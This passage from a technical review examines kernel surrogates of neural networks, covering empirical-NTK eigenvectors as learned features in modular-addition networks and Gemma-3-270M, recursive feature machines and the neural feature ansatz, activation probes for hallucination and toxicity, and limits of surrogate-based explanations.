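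The certificate also does not account for feature learning. When labels change, it updates the weights $\alpha_i$ but keeps the kernel fixed, whereas in a network that learns features, flipped labels can change the kernel too. Using the trained network's empirical NTK would not solve this, because that kernel comes from training on the original labels, and each attack could produce a different one.

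A failed label certificate is easier to test on a real network, because the solver returns the labels that change the SVM's prediction and one can retrain the network on them. If the network's prediction also changes, the network has the same weakness at that width. Otherwise, this attack doesn't work on the network, but others still may.

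## Finding learned features in the kernel's eigenvectors

Researchers can also use a trained network's kernel to look for features the network has learned, such as a colour, a part of speech or the sum of two numbers. They compute the eigenvectors of the kernel's Gram matrix over a dataset and check whether these match recognisable properties of the inputs.

### What an eigenvector measures

For a network with one output, let $J$ be the table of output gradients after training, with one row per example. The Gram matrix of the empirical NTK is then $K = JJ^\top$. An eigenvector $v$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ has one entry per example and satisfies $Kv = \lambda v$. If $v$ has length 1, so does the vector $u = J^\top v/\sqrt\lambda$, which has one entry per parameter, and

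$$Ju = \sqrt\lambda\,v.$$

Moving the parameters a small distance $\varepsilon$ along $u$ therefore changes the output on example $i$ by about $\varepsilon\sqrt\lambda\,v_i$. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the pattern of output changes that a small parameter step can produce most strongly. If its large entries all belong to pictures of red objects, it is a candidate detector for red.

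An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue isn't necessarily important for the task. Kernel regression without a penalty fits the training targets as $y = \sum_j v_j(v_j\cdot y)$, where the eigenvalues cancel, so an eigenvector contributes to this fit only if it correlates with the targets.

### Early studies on images

*Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* (2020) plotted MNIST digits by their entries in the top two eigenvectors. The entries were unrelated to the labels before training but clearly related to them afterwards.

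Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, turned each eigenvector into a function that also applies to new inputs,

$$f^{(j)}(x) = \frac1{\lambda_j}\,k_x^\top v_j\,(v_j\cdot y),$$

where $k_x$ lists the similarities between $x$ and the training inputs. These functions add up exactly to the kernel's prediction. On MNIST and on cars and planes from CIFAR-10, those with large eigenvalues tended to keep working when an attacker slightly altered the image. Many others predicted the label but failed under attack. One of the leading functions seemed to respond to an image's dominant colour and another to horizontal edges. These were infinite-width kernels, so the functions reflect the data and the architecture, not what a particular network learned.

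Also in 2022, Loo, Hasani and colleagues examined the kernels of trained ResNet-18 networks in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*. They found visually interpretable eigenvectors after adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, but not before training or after standard training. They also froze the kernel of a network after standard training and used it to fit a new linear classifier to ordinary images. This classifier got about 41% of attacked CIFAR-10 images right, varying by about 10 points between runs, while the network itself got almost none right. The kernel therefore contained robust features that the network's own predictions hardly relied on.

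### A task with a known solution

Judging eigenvectors by eye is subjective. A stricter test needs a network whose features researchers already know, such as one trained on modular addition. The task is to add two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and give the remainder after dividing the sum by $p$. With $p = 29$, for example, 20 plus 15 gives 6.

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the task in a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. Each neuron has a frequency $k$ and turns the two numbers into angles,

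$$A = \frac{2\pi k a}{p} + \varphi_1, \qquad B = \frac{2\pi k b}{p} + \varphi_2,$$

where $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are random offsets. It adds the cosines of the angles and squares the sum:

$$(\cos A + \cos B)^2 = 1 + \tfrac12\cos 2A + \tfrac12\cos 2B + \cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B).$$

The term $\cos(A+B)$ depends on $a+b$. The output for answer $q$ multiplies each neuron by $\cos(2\pi kq/p + \varphi_1 + \varphi_2)$, which turns this term into $\frac12\cos(2\pi k(a+b-q)/p)$ plus a term with a random offset. When $q$ is the right answer, the first cosine equals 1 at every frequency, so the contributions add up, while for any other $q$ they cancel. The remaining terms have random offsets and roughly cancel. Gromov found that ordinary training arrives at approximately these weights. The sines and cosines of $2\pi ka/p$, and the same functions of $b$ and $a+b$, are the network's Fourier features.

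Networks often learn this task by grokking, where accuracy on new examples jumps suddenly, long after the network has fitted its training data. Gromov observed this under plain gradient descent with no penalty on the weights. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer Transformer, a small version of the architecture behind most language models. It fitted its training pairs early but took about 10,000 passes through them to generalise, and it did not grok without regularisation. The Fourier mechanism grew gradually before the jump, and the jump came as the weight penalty removed what the network had memorised.

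That Transformer used only five key frequencies. Removing them reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. These results are direct evidence that the network depends on these features.

### The two blocks in a small network

In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2026, first released in October 2025), Lin tested whether the kernel's eigenvectors recover these features. Lin uses the empirical NTK either for one class at a time (the per-class kernel) or for all classes together, in one matrix with a row for each pair of example and class (the flattened kernel). Restricting the gradients to one layer's weights shows which layer a feature belongs to.

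The first network used Gromov's design, with $p = 29$ and 512 hidden neurons, and trained on 70% of the 841 possible pairs. After training, its kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply after the 56th eigenvector and again after the 112th. Lin compared each block of 56 eigenvectors with families of Fourier features by summing squared cosines. The score reaches 28 if the block contains a whole family. The first block scored about 27.5 each for the functions of $a$ and the functions of $b$, and the second scored about 26.5 each for the functions of $a+b$ and the functions of $a-b$. If the comparison covers all 841 pairs, 56 random directions would score about 1.9.

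However, the first block is already there before training. The inputs are lists of zeros with a 1 marking each number, so the inner product $x\cdot x'$ counts how many of the two numbers a pair of inputs shares. With independent starting weights of mean zero and equal variance, the expected first-layer kernel is proportional to $(x\cdot x')^2$. Its eigenvectors follow from counting:

| Functions of the two numbers | Dimensions | Relative eigenvalue before training |
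|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 60 |
| Functions of $a$ alone or $b$ alone, averaging to zero | 56 | 31 |
| Everything else, including functions of $a+b$ and $a-b$ | 784 | 2 |

Lin gives a similar explanation based on the symmetry of the data. The first block therefore reflects how the task presents its inputs, not what the network learned.

The scores are also weak evidence for Fourier features in particular. With $p = 29$, the 14 sines and 14 cosines of $a$ can be combined to make any function of $a$ that averages to zero, so a network that encoded $a$ quite differently could score just as well. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) suggests that ReLU networks on this task tend towards square waves instead of cosines, and Lin's score couldn't distinguish the two.

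The second block is better evidence because it is absent at first and appears when the network groks, at around 90 passes through the data. The match between the eigenvectors and the features improves smoothly, and fastest near the start of grokking. Training therefore changed the kernel so that it groups pairs by their sum and difference.

But the network doesn't use the difference to choose its answer. Squaring produces both $\cos(A+B)$ and $\cos(A-B)$, and the random offsets then cancel $\cos(A-B)$ in the output. The eigenvectors therefore include something the network computes and discards. The target for each class depends only on $a+b$, so over all 841 pairs, kernel regression would use only 28 of the 112 dimensions in the two blocks. The network still uses the functions of $a$ and $b$ as intermediate steps.

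No theorem predicts the second block. These networks are well outside lazy training, and Lin describes the study as empirical work motivated by theory. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of how two-layer networks with very small starting weights learn features. It predicts that networks like Gromov's learn Fourier features in decreasing order of coefficient size. The theory helps explain why the network learns these features, but not why they appear among the kernel's leading eigenvectors.

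### A stricter test in a Transformer

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one-layer Transformers use far fewer frequencies than fully connected networks. The Transformers are therefore a stricter test, because the eigenvectors must match a few particular frequencies instead of every function of $a$ or $a+b$.

Lin's main Transformer used two key frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, so a perfect score was 4. In the final layer, which turns activations into logits, the leading eigenvectors scored 3.97 for functions of $a+b$, and the next group scored 3.92 for functions of the separate inputs. Random directions scored about 0.1.

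Four more training runs gave weaker results. The table gives scores as a percentage of the maximum.

| Key frequencies | Test accuracy | Separate inputs, first layer after attention | Sum, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| 4 | 96.9% | 92% | 80% |
| 3 | 91.9% | 77% | 71% |
| 4 | 67.0% | 68% | 55% |

The match is worse in the runs with lower test accuracy. This may support the method, since a network that has only partly learned the algorithm should have less clear Fourier features. However, four runs are too few to be sure.

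The best scores also don't depend on the NTK, because the final layer's kernel, like the last-layer kernel described earlier, contains only inner products between activations. Its eigenvectors are the ones given by principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most, if the average isn't subtracted first. The kernel adds information about how activations affect the output only in earlier layers, such as the one in the table's third column.

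### Grammar in a language model

Lin then applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small language model with 18 layers and a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. Lin used 1,024 passages of 64 tokens each from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The flattened kernel would have 268 million rows and take up about 288 petabytes in single precision.

The Lanczos method finds the leading eigenvectors without storing this matrix. It starts with a random vector, repeatedly multiplies by $K$, and makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. These vectors soon capture the directions with the largest eigenvalues, which can then be extracted from a much smaller matrix. Standard software for computing gradients can evaluate each product $Kv = J(J^\top v)$ without building $K$. Lin also shortened the vectors by using the 640 activations that determine the logits instead of the logits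 themselves. Each eigenvector then forms a table of 1,024 passages by 640 activations. A single pattern accounts for most of the table and gives each passage one score.

For each layer, Lin computed 25 eigenvectors from the gradients of one weight matrix and compared them with the first 25 principal components of that layer's activations. The features were 14 grammatical properties of the word the model was about to produce. For each property and method, Lin chose the best of 450 candidates on half of the passages and tested it on the other half. Lin measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the property scores higher than a random one without it, where chance is 0.5.

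| Property of the next word | Best eigenvector | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitive verb | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Noun | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Past tense | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Third person | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Plural | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Determiner, such as "the" | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The eigenvectors had a small but fairly consistent advantage. They did better on 13 of the 14 properties, and their average advantage across all 14 was 0.03. With three other random selections of passages, they did better on 14 of 14, 11 of 14 and 11 of 13 properties.

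However, the test suits the kernel because the kernel's gradients measure what changes the next word, and the properties describe the next word. Activations also carry information about the text so far, which may take up some of their principal components. The result might differ for a property such as which character a story is about.

Testing on separate passages prevents a lucky match from inflating the results, but choosing among the 450 eigenvectors still requires labels. To find unknown features, someone would have to read the passages that score highest on an eigenvector and guess what they share. Lin gives examples where this works, including one eigenvector for which the next word in each of the top 20 passages was a verb, usually after phrases like "started to" or "wanted to". But Lin chose these examples because they were easy to interpret, so they don't show how many of the 450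 eigenvectors have a clear meaning.

Lin did not compare the method with sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features in language models. These are networks trained to reconstruct activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Lin argues that about 65,000 tokens are too few to train one, and that the kernel method has the advantage of working with so little data. But the method could still be compared with an autoencoder already trained on more text.

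Lin also acknowledges that the evidence is correlational. Nanda and colleagues showed experimentally that removing Fourier features damages a network, but nobody has shown that changing Gemma along one of these eigenvectors changes its grammar.

### Families of superconductors

In October 2026, Kaplan and colleagues independently analysed the eigenvectors of their superconductor network's trained kernel. Fewer than ten eigenvalues stood out from the rest, and a map with two coordinates captured 92% of the variation in the kernel's features. The team grouped the materials on such a map into eight clusters and named each cluster by inspecting the 200 compounds nearest its centre. Several clusters matched known families, including iron-based superconductors and cuprates, but others were hard to label.

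The network received no family labels, and this method finds groups without choosing eigenvectors to match known answers. It is still unclear how much of the grouping came from training. Cuprates all contain copper and oxygen, for example, so clustering the chemical formulas directly might separate them too. The link between CeCoIn₅ and YbRh₂Si₂ described earlier can't come from shared elements, but it is only one example.

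## Kernel machines that learn features

A recursive feature machine (RFM) learns its own features, unlike the kernels in the previous section, which take theirs from a trained network. It fits a kernel regression, measures which input directions affect the predictions most, gives those directions more weight in the kernel's distance, and fits again. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* and proposed that neural networks learn features in much the same way. A later version of the paper appeared in *Science* in 2024.

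### Learning which inputs matter

The kernel measures distance with a matrix $M$:

$$K_M(x,z) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-z\rVert_M}{L}\right), \qquad \lVert x-z\rVert_M^2 = (x-z)^\top M(x-z).$$

1. Set $M$ to the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance.
2. Fit kernel regression with $K_M$. This has the usual closed-form solution $f$.
3. Compute the gradient of $f$ with respect to its input at each of the $n$ training examples, and average the outer products:

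$$M_{\text{new}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top.$$

4. Replace $M$ with this matrix, or a power of it, and return to step 2.

The matrix in step 3 is the average gradient outer product (AGOP). It uses gradients of the output with respect to the input, whereas the neural tangent kernel uses gradients with respect to the parameters. Each diagonal entry is the mean squared slope along one input coordinate. The leading eigenvectors are the directions in which a small change to the input affects the output most.

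Suppose that the target is the first of two inputs, $y = x_1$, and that the training points are the four corners $(\pm1,\pm1)$. With the kernel $\exp(-\frac12\lVert x-z\rVert_M^2)$, symmetry keeps $M$ diagonal, with weights $m_1$ and $m_2$. At every training point, the slopes of the fitted function have sizes

$$\frac{2m_1}{e^{2m_1}-1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2m_2}{e^{2m_2}+1},$$

and their squares are the next round's weights.

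| Round | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Prediction at $(1, 3)$, where the target is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.057 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.819 | 0.0029 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.156 | 0.000008 | 1.00 |

The model fits the four training points exactly in every round. In round 1, its prediction at $(1,3)$ is poor because that point is far from all the data under the kernel's distance. By round 4, the second input hardly affects distance, so the point is effectively at $(1,1)$.

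The result depends on the kernel's overall scale. Rescaling $M$ after each round so that its larger weight is 1 makes the weight on $x_2$ settle at about 0.76 instead of vanishing. At that scale, the fitted function keeps falling off steeply between the training points in both directions. The AGOP measures the sensitivity of the fitted function, which may differ from that of the target.

### Do networks learn the same matrix?

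Let $W$ be the weight matrix of a network's first layer. Then $W^\top W$ shows how strongly that layer responds to each input direction. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that after training, $W^\top W$ is proportional to the network's AGOP, a claim they call the neural feature ansatz. They make the same claim for deeper layers, with gradients taken with respect to the layer's input. Later versions allow $W^\top W$ to be proportional to a power of the AGOP, often the square root.

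Some resemblance is automatic. If the network is $f(x) = g(Wx)$, the chain rule gives

$$\text{AGOP} = W^\top\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\nabla g(Wx_i)\,\nabla g(Wx_i)^\top\Big)W.$$

The claim would hold exactly if the matrix in the middle were a multiple of the identity. *Feature learning as alignment* (2024) shows that the claim means that training aligns $W$ with this matrix. It also notes that the correlation is below 1 in practice and depends on the architecture and training.

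On four tasks with photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found correlations of 0.97 or more for the first layer. Across 121 tabular tasks, the median correlation for networks with five hidden layers was above 0.85. They started the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted the starting weights before comparing, which removes much of what did not come from training. Their proofs cover narrower cases, such as a single training example, a single training step, or later layers with random weights.

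Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the claim holds for $L$-layer linear networks in the form $W^\top W = \text{AGOP}^{1/L}$, where the power depends on depth. The result requires either initial weights that are balanced between layers or a penalty on the weights, which balances them during training.

They also found a small ReLU network for which no power works. Its target is the sum of the positive parts of $x_1$ and $x_2$, with inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants. Two hidden neurons, one for each input, fit this exactly, and then

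$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{AGOP} = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The AGOP has off-diagonal entries because both slopes are non-zero in one quadrant. Yet the cosine similarity of the two matrices is 0.89, and the Pearson correlation between their entries is exactly 1, because adding a constant to every entry doesn't change the Pearson correlation. A high correlation is therefore weaker evidence of proportionality than it seems, at least for small matrices.

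Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) built a more extreme case in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*. The target is $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, and all but about one in 100,000 inputs are $(1,1,0,0)$. The output there depends only on $x_1$ and $x_2$, so these two coordinates dominate the AGOP. But fitting $x_3x_4$ requires larger weights, because its coefficient is 50 times greater. The cosine similarity between $W^\top W$ and the AGOP was below 0.068.

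They derived an alternative from the same condition as representer points: when training with a weight penalty $\frac\lambda2\lVert W\rVert^2$ ends, the gradient is zero. Multiplying that condition by $W^\top$ gives

$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i(\nabla_h\ell_i)\,h_i^\top,$$

where $h_i$ is the layer's input for example $i$ and $\nabla_h\ell_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to it. In the extreme case, this formula had a similarity of 0.994. It is exact at the end of training but agrees poorly with the weights during most of it. For kernels based on inner products, Boix-Adsera and colleagues showed that the formula and the AGOP add up the same terms with different weights. In a modular arithmetic task the two sets of weights were almost proportional, which helps explain why the original claim often works.

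### What a surrogate gains

The NTK of an infinitely wide network cannot adapt to its task, and an after kernel adapts only through the network's training. An RFM adapts on its own, and each fit is still a formula that splits exactly into contributions from training examples. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest using an RFM to approximate the after kernel without training a network.

RFMs do much better than fixed kernels on sparse parities. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained RFMs on products of four out of 50 coordinates, using 50,000 examples. By the bound given earlier, a fixed kernel that treats all coordinates alike would still average at least 78% of the error of a constant guess. The RFMs learned the task and put their weight on the right four coordinates. The first fit must be poor, but if its slopes are slightly larger along the relevant coordinates, the next rounds can amplify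 that difference.

The gain is smaller on ordinary data. Across 121 tabular datasets, Radhakrishnan and colleagues report an average accuracy of 85.4% for the RFM, 83.8% for the same kernel without feature learning and 79.4% for a neural network. The RFM took 40 minutes in total and the networks took five hours. But the RFM is six points more accurate than the network, so it does not imitate the network closely.

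Similar features do not guarantee similar predictions. On 12 tasks with photographs of faces, the leading eigenvector of the RFM's matrix had a correlation above 0.99 with that of the network's first layer, although the models had only learned from the same data and neither was fitted to the other. Tansley and colleagues show that matching AGOPs are neither sufficient nor necessary for a close fit. Adding a constant to a function can shift its predictions by any amount but leaves its AGOP unchanged. Conversely, $x_2 + \frac1n\cos(n^2x_1)$ approaches $x_2$ as $n$ grows, but its slope along $x_1$ becomes very large, so the two functions' AGOPs differ.

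The matrix $M$ is also limited to stretching and rotating the original inputs, which corresponds to a network's first layer. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes an extension called Deep RFM, which repeats the process layer by layer. After each fit, Deep RFM transforms the data with $M^{1/2}$ and passes the result through random nonlinear features.

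One can also compute the AGOP of the network itself, without a surrogate. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this for a network that detected lipstick with 91% accuracy, and the matrix highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points, while replacing the highlighted eye region lowered it by 27.2. This test is stronger evidence that the network relies on the eyes than the matrix alone, because it measures what happens when the feature changes.

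### Late generalisation without gradient descent

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained RFMs on arithmetic modulo 61, a task that networks often learn by grokking. Test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. As in the two-input example, the RFMs fitted the training data exactly in every round, so falling training error cannot explain the late jump. The jump also does not require gradient descent, which RFMs do not use.

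The matrix $M$ changed gradually before the jump. One of its blocks has an entry for each pair of first and second numbers. For addition and subtraction, this block became circulant, meaning each row repeats the row above, shifted by one place, so the entries depend only on the difference between the two numbers. In a mirrored version, they depend on the sum. For multiplication and division, the same pattern appeared after the researchers reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

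The distance from a circulant pattern fell almost steadily over the first ten rounds, even while the test loss was flat. The AGOP's similarity to its final value also rose gradually. Computing the first measure requires knowing the expected pattern, and computing the second requires the finished model, so neither can predict a jump in an unfamiliar task.

To test whether this pattern was enough, Mallinar and colleagues used a random circulant matrix to transform the inputs to an ordinary Gaussian kernel. The kernel generalised without learning any features, and did better than the RFM. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of the possible pairs reached 100% accuracy within several hundred passes on inputs transformed this way, but not within 3,000 passes on the original inputs. In networks trained normally, $W^\top W$ had a similar block pattern and its correlation with the square root of the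 AGOP was 0.92 to 0.96.

A theorem shows that a quadratic kernel with suitable circulant blocks computes modular subtraction by the same Fourier method that neural networks use. The proof assumes a separate matrix for each possible answer and training on every pair of numbers, so it does not explain why an RFM finds circulant features from only some of the pairs.

### Where networks do better

The match no longer holds when some training labels are wrong, as Pasternak (2025) documents in *K-Inverse-RFM*, a master's thesis. The networks and the RFM were trained on arithmetic modulo 61, using half of the possible pairs, with up to 32% of the training labels wrong. The networks kept a test accuracy above 80%, but at the highest noise level the RFM was 68 percentage points behind.

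Pasternak traced the gap to the features. A Laplace kernel applied to the first-layer activations of a network trained with 16% wrong labels was almost perfectly accurate at every noise level. Kernel regression can therefore cope with wrong labels if it has good features. The RFM probably fails to find good features because it fits the wrong labels almost exactly, so the slopes in its AGOP reflect those labels too.

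Missing data also hurt the RFM more than the network. When Pasternak drew the training pairs with replacement, so that some appeared twice and others not at all, the RFM's accuracy fell almost in proportion to the number of distinct pairs. The network did better than the RFM in six of seven cases where certain kinds of pairs, such as all those with odd numbers, were left out of the multiplication data.

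The proposed remedy multiplies the labels by the inverse of the Gram matrix before each fit, averages the AGOP over several rounds and uses a stronger penalty. On average, it closed 64% of the gap under label noise. Pasternak attributes the gain to sharing information between classes, but the multiplication transforms each class's labels separately. The penalty was also 1,000 times larger than the ordinary RFM's, which could itself have reduced the influence of wrong labels. These experiments therefore do not show why the remedy works.

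An RFM used as a surrogate may learn different features from a network trained on the same flawed labels. Fitting the RFM to the network's outputs might help, but these experiments did not include that.

### Exact behaviour in the linear case

In October 2026, Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens in every round when the predictor is linear, in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*. The gradient of a linear predictor $f(x) = Fx$ is the same everywhere, so its AGOP is simply $F^\top F$. With unlimited data and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, each direction evolves independently. If $\sigma$ is the strength of the true relationship along a direction and $w_t$ is its current weight, then

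$$f_t = \frac{\sigma w_t}{w_t+\lambda}, \qquad w_{t+1} = \sqrt{f_t^2+\epsilon}.$$

Here $f_t$ is the fitted strength, $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the weights positive. All weights start at 1. A direction with no true effect drops to the minimum weight after the first update, so that update identifies the relevant directions and later updates only reweight them.

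With $\lambda = 0.2$ and a negligible $\epsilon$, a direction of strength 1 has fitted strengths of 0.83, 0.81 and 0.80 in the first three rounds, while a direction of strength 0.1 has fitted strengths of 0.083, 0.029 and 0.013. In the limit, the procedure subtracts $\lambda$ from every strength above $\lambda$ and shrinks weaker directions to nearly zero.

With $n$ examples and $d$ inputs, the learned matrix differs from this ideal by an amount of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The error does not build up over the rounds, even though each round reuses the same data. On any fixed dataset, the procedure converges to the unique solution of a regression with a smoothed trace-norm penalty, which favours predictors that use few directions, so the result, unlike a network's, does not depend on a random starting point. However, a linear predictor cannot represent parities or modular addition, so the theory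 does not explain the late jump or the failures in Pasternak's experiments.

### Detecting concepts in language models

An RFM can also take a network's internal activations as its input. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) used this to detect concepts such as falsehood or toxicity in text given to a language model:

1. Collect texts with labels that say whether each contains the concept.
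2. Run the model on each text and record the activations at the last token in every layer.
3. Fit an RFM in each layer to predict the label from the activations.
4. Take the leading eigenvectors of its AGOP as concept directions, and project the activations onto them.
5. Combine the projections from all layers in a final predictor, which can be a linear regression or another RFM.

This kind of predictor, trained on activations to detect a property, is called a probe. The table gives F1 scores for probes on Llama-3.1-8B. An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. "Hallucinations" are false statements that a model has made up. Each probe column shows the best result among several variants, and the probes without an RFM use linear or logistic regression.

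| Benchmark and what it detects | Best probe with an RFM | Best probe without one | Llama asked directly | GPT-4o asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, hallucinated answers | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.525 | 0.661 |
| HaluEval, general hallucinations | 0.721 | 0.711 | 0.542 | 0.661 |
| FAVA, text with any hallucination | 0.652 | 0.620 | 0.000 | 0.660 |
| HaluEval-Wild, six types of risky query | 0.674 | 0.658 | 0.373 | 0.404 |
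| AgentHarm, harmful content | 0.815 | 0.798 | 0.575 | 0.127 |
| ToxicChat, toxic content | 0.729 | 0.687 | 0.426 | 0.544 |
| TruthGen, untruthful responses | 0.890 | 0.887 | 0.845 | 0.899 |

Reading the activations usually worked much better than asking the same model. The RFM itself added little, beating the best other probe by 0.003 to 0.042. On HaluEval-Wild, which had only 50 test queries, the uncertainty was about 0.05. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B, a purely linear method was the best probe on ToxicChat.

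Beaglehole and colleagues emphasise that their probes beat GPT-4o on most tasks. On FAVA, the probes have higher accuracy but not higher F1. The paper reports identical GPT-4o scores for both HaluEval tasks, so one may be a copying error. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well current models would judge the same texts.

### Comparisons with simpler directions

In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) tested single directions as detectors for 11 concepts in four language models, with random directions as a control. The table shows the range of average accuracy across the four models. Guessing would score about 50%.

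| Direction | Average over all layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 93–97% | 98–99% |
| Learned by fine-tuning | 68–74% | 89–97% |
| Random, or a single neuron | 64–69% | 85–96% |

A random direction can reach 96% at the best layer because the two groups of texts often differ along many directions, and picking the best of dozens of layers favors chance matches. Some of the tasks were also easy, such as distinguishing requests for C++ code from requests for Python. A high score at one selected layer is therefore poor evidence of a special concept direction. The RFM's consistency across layers is better evidence.

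Hsu and colleagues compared the RFM with two simpler methods, logistic regression and mean difference, for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the model's output. Mean difference subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. With a fixed steering strength, one of the simpler methods did best on every model. When the strength adapted to the text, the RFM was best or tied for best on all four models. They did not compare the RFM's detection accuracy with that of the other two methods.

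When extracting a concept's direction, the choice of token may matter more than the choice of method. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, extracted directions from different tokens at the end of the same prompts. Steering performance varied greatly with the token, whether the directions came from an RFM, linear or logistic regression, mean difference or principal component analysis. The direction found for a concept therefore depends partly on how researchers extract it.

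### What the probe may have learned by itself

A successful probe shows that a predictor can recover the concept from the activations, but not that the language model uses it. The AGOP is computed from the probe's gradients, so its eigenvectors show what the probe responds to, whereas the eigenvectors Lin studied come from gradients of the network's own outputs.

A flexible probe may even learn the concept from its own training labels. Suppose that the activations encode the city and the country in statements such as "Lyon is in France", but not whether the two match. Given enough labelled examples, a kernel machine could memorise which pairs are correct and detect false statements even though the language model never computed whether they were true. Testing the probe on cities absent from its training data would expose this. A linear probe is much less able to memorise pairs, and the strong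 results of linear regression suggest that most of the information in these benchmarks was already easy to extract from the activations.

Even a linear probe can detect something other than the intended concept. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote many of the responses in TruthGen, so a probe could partly rely on differences in style between their truthful and untruthful answers. Beaglehole and colleagues also applied the directions learned from HaluEval's question-answering task to its general task. The score fell from 0.94 on the original task to 0.72 on the general one, which suggests that some of the signal carries over, although the general task may also be harder.

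Steering tests whether a direction affects the model, but it cannot confirm which concept the direction represents. Hsu and colleagues found that random directions could steer models on several tasks if the steering strength adapted to the text. Directions learned by fine-tuning also steered well, but they were only slightly better than random ones at detecting the concepts. Beaglehole and colleagues point out that the direction that best separates two groups of activations can differ from the one that turns one group into the other.

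## Does a close fit explain the network?

The case for explaining a network through a surrogate has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The surrogate's outputs closely match the network's outputs.
2. People understand how the surrogate produces its outputs.
3. Therefore, people understand how the network produces its outputs.

The first premise is based on a measurement that covers only the tested inputs. The second depends on the people as well as the model. Even if both are true, the conclusion also assumes that two models with matching outputs compute them in the same way.

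### When the match breaks down

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified versions of a network still match it on unfamiliar inputs. They trained two-layer Transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. Each network had to choose the right closing bracket, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. Transformers do this through attention, which compares a vector for the current position with vectors for earlier positions and draws information from the best matches.

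The researchers simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. They kept only the few directions in which these vectors varied most, replaced each vector with the nearest of a few cluster centres, or made each position attend only to its best match. The first method is equivalent to keeping the leading eigenvectors of the vectors' inner-product kernel.

With only four directions, the simplified network almost always made the same prediction as the original on bracket structures from the training data. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the four-direction version often gave different answers. The single-best-match version matched the original except on nesting deeper than any in training, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. A simplified model can therefore make a network look either less or more capable than it is.

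Friedman and colleagues found that the leading directions encoded coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even. That was enough for familiar sequences, but the network used finer distinctions on new ones. Including unfamiliar sequences in the data used to choose the directions might help, but a feature that accounts for little of the variation could still be left out, even if the network depends on it.

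A repeat of the test used four-layer Transformers that predicted the next character in Java code, simplifying one attention component at a time. Agreement with the original model was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. When the next character belonged to a name used earlier in the code, simplifying one particular component reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. More deeply nested Java code caused no visible drop, so unfamiliar inputs do not always reduce agreement.

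These networks were small, and each simplification left most of the network unchanged. A kernel surrogate replaces the whole network, so it can differ from it in more ways. In the backdoor experiment described earlier, for example, most of the surrogates matched the network less well on poisoned images than on clean ones.

### Explicit but hard to read

A kernel surrogate's exact sum may have 50,000 terms and depend on similarity scores that are hard to interpret (see the first section). Length alone is a problem. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 participants in which longer explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied.

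An explanation that shows only the largest terms is shorter, but Engel and colleagues found that a few training images account for little of a surrogate's logit. The top examples may also be uninformative. *RelatIF* (2020) reports that influence functions often picked the same training example, usually one the model had misclassified, for many different test images. Such an example has a large effect on the parameters and so affects many predictions, but it does little to explain any one of them.

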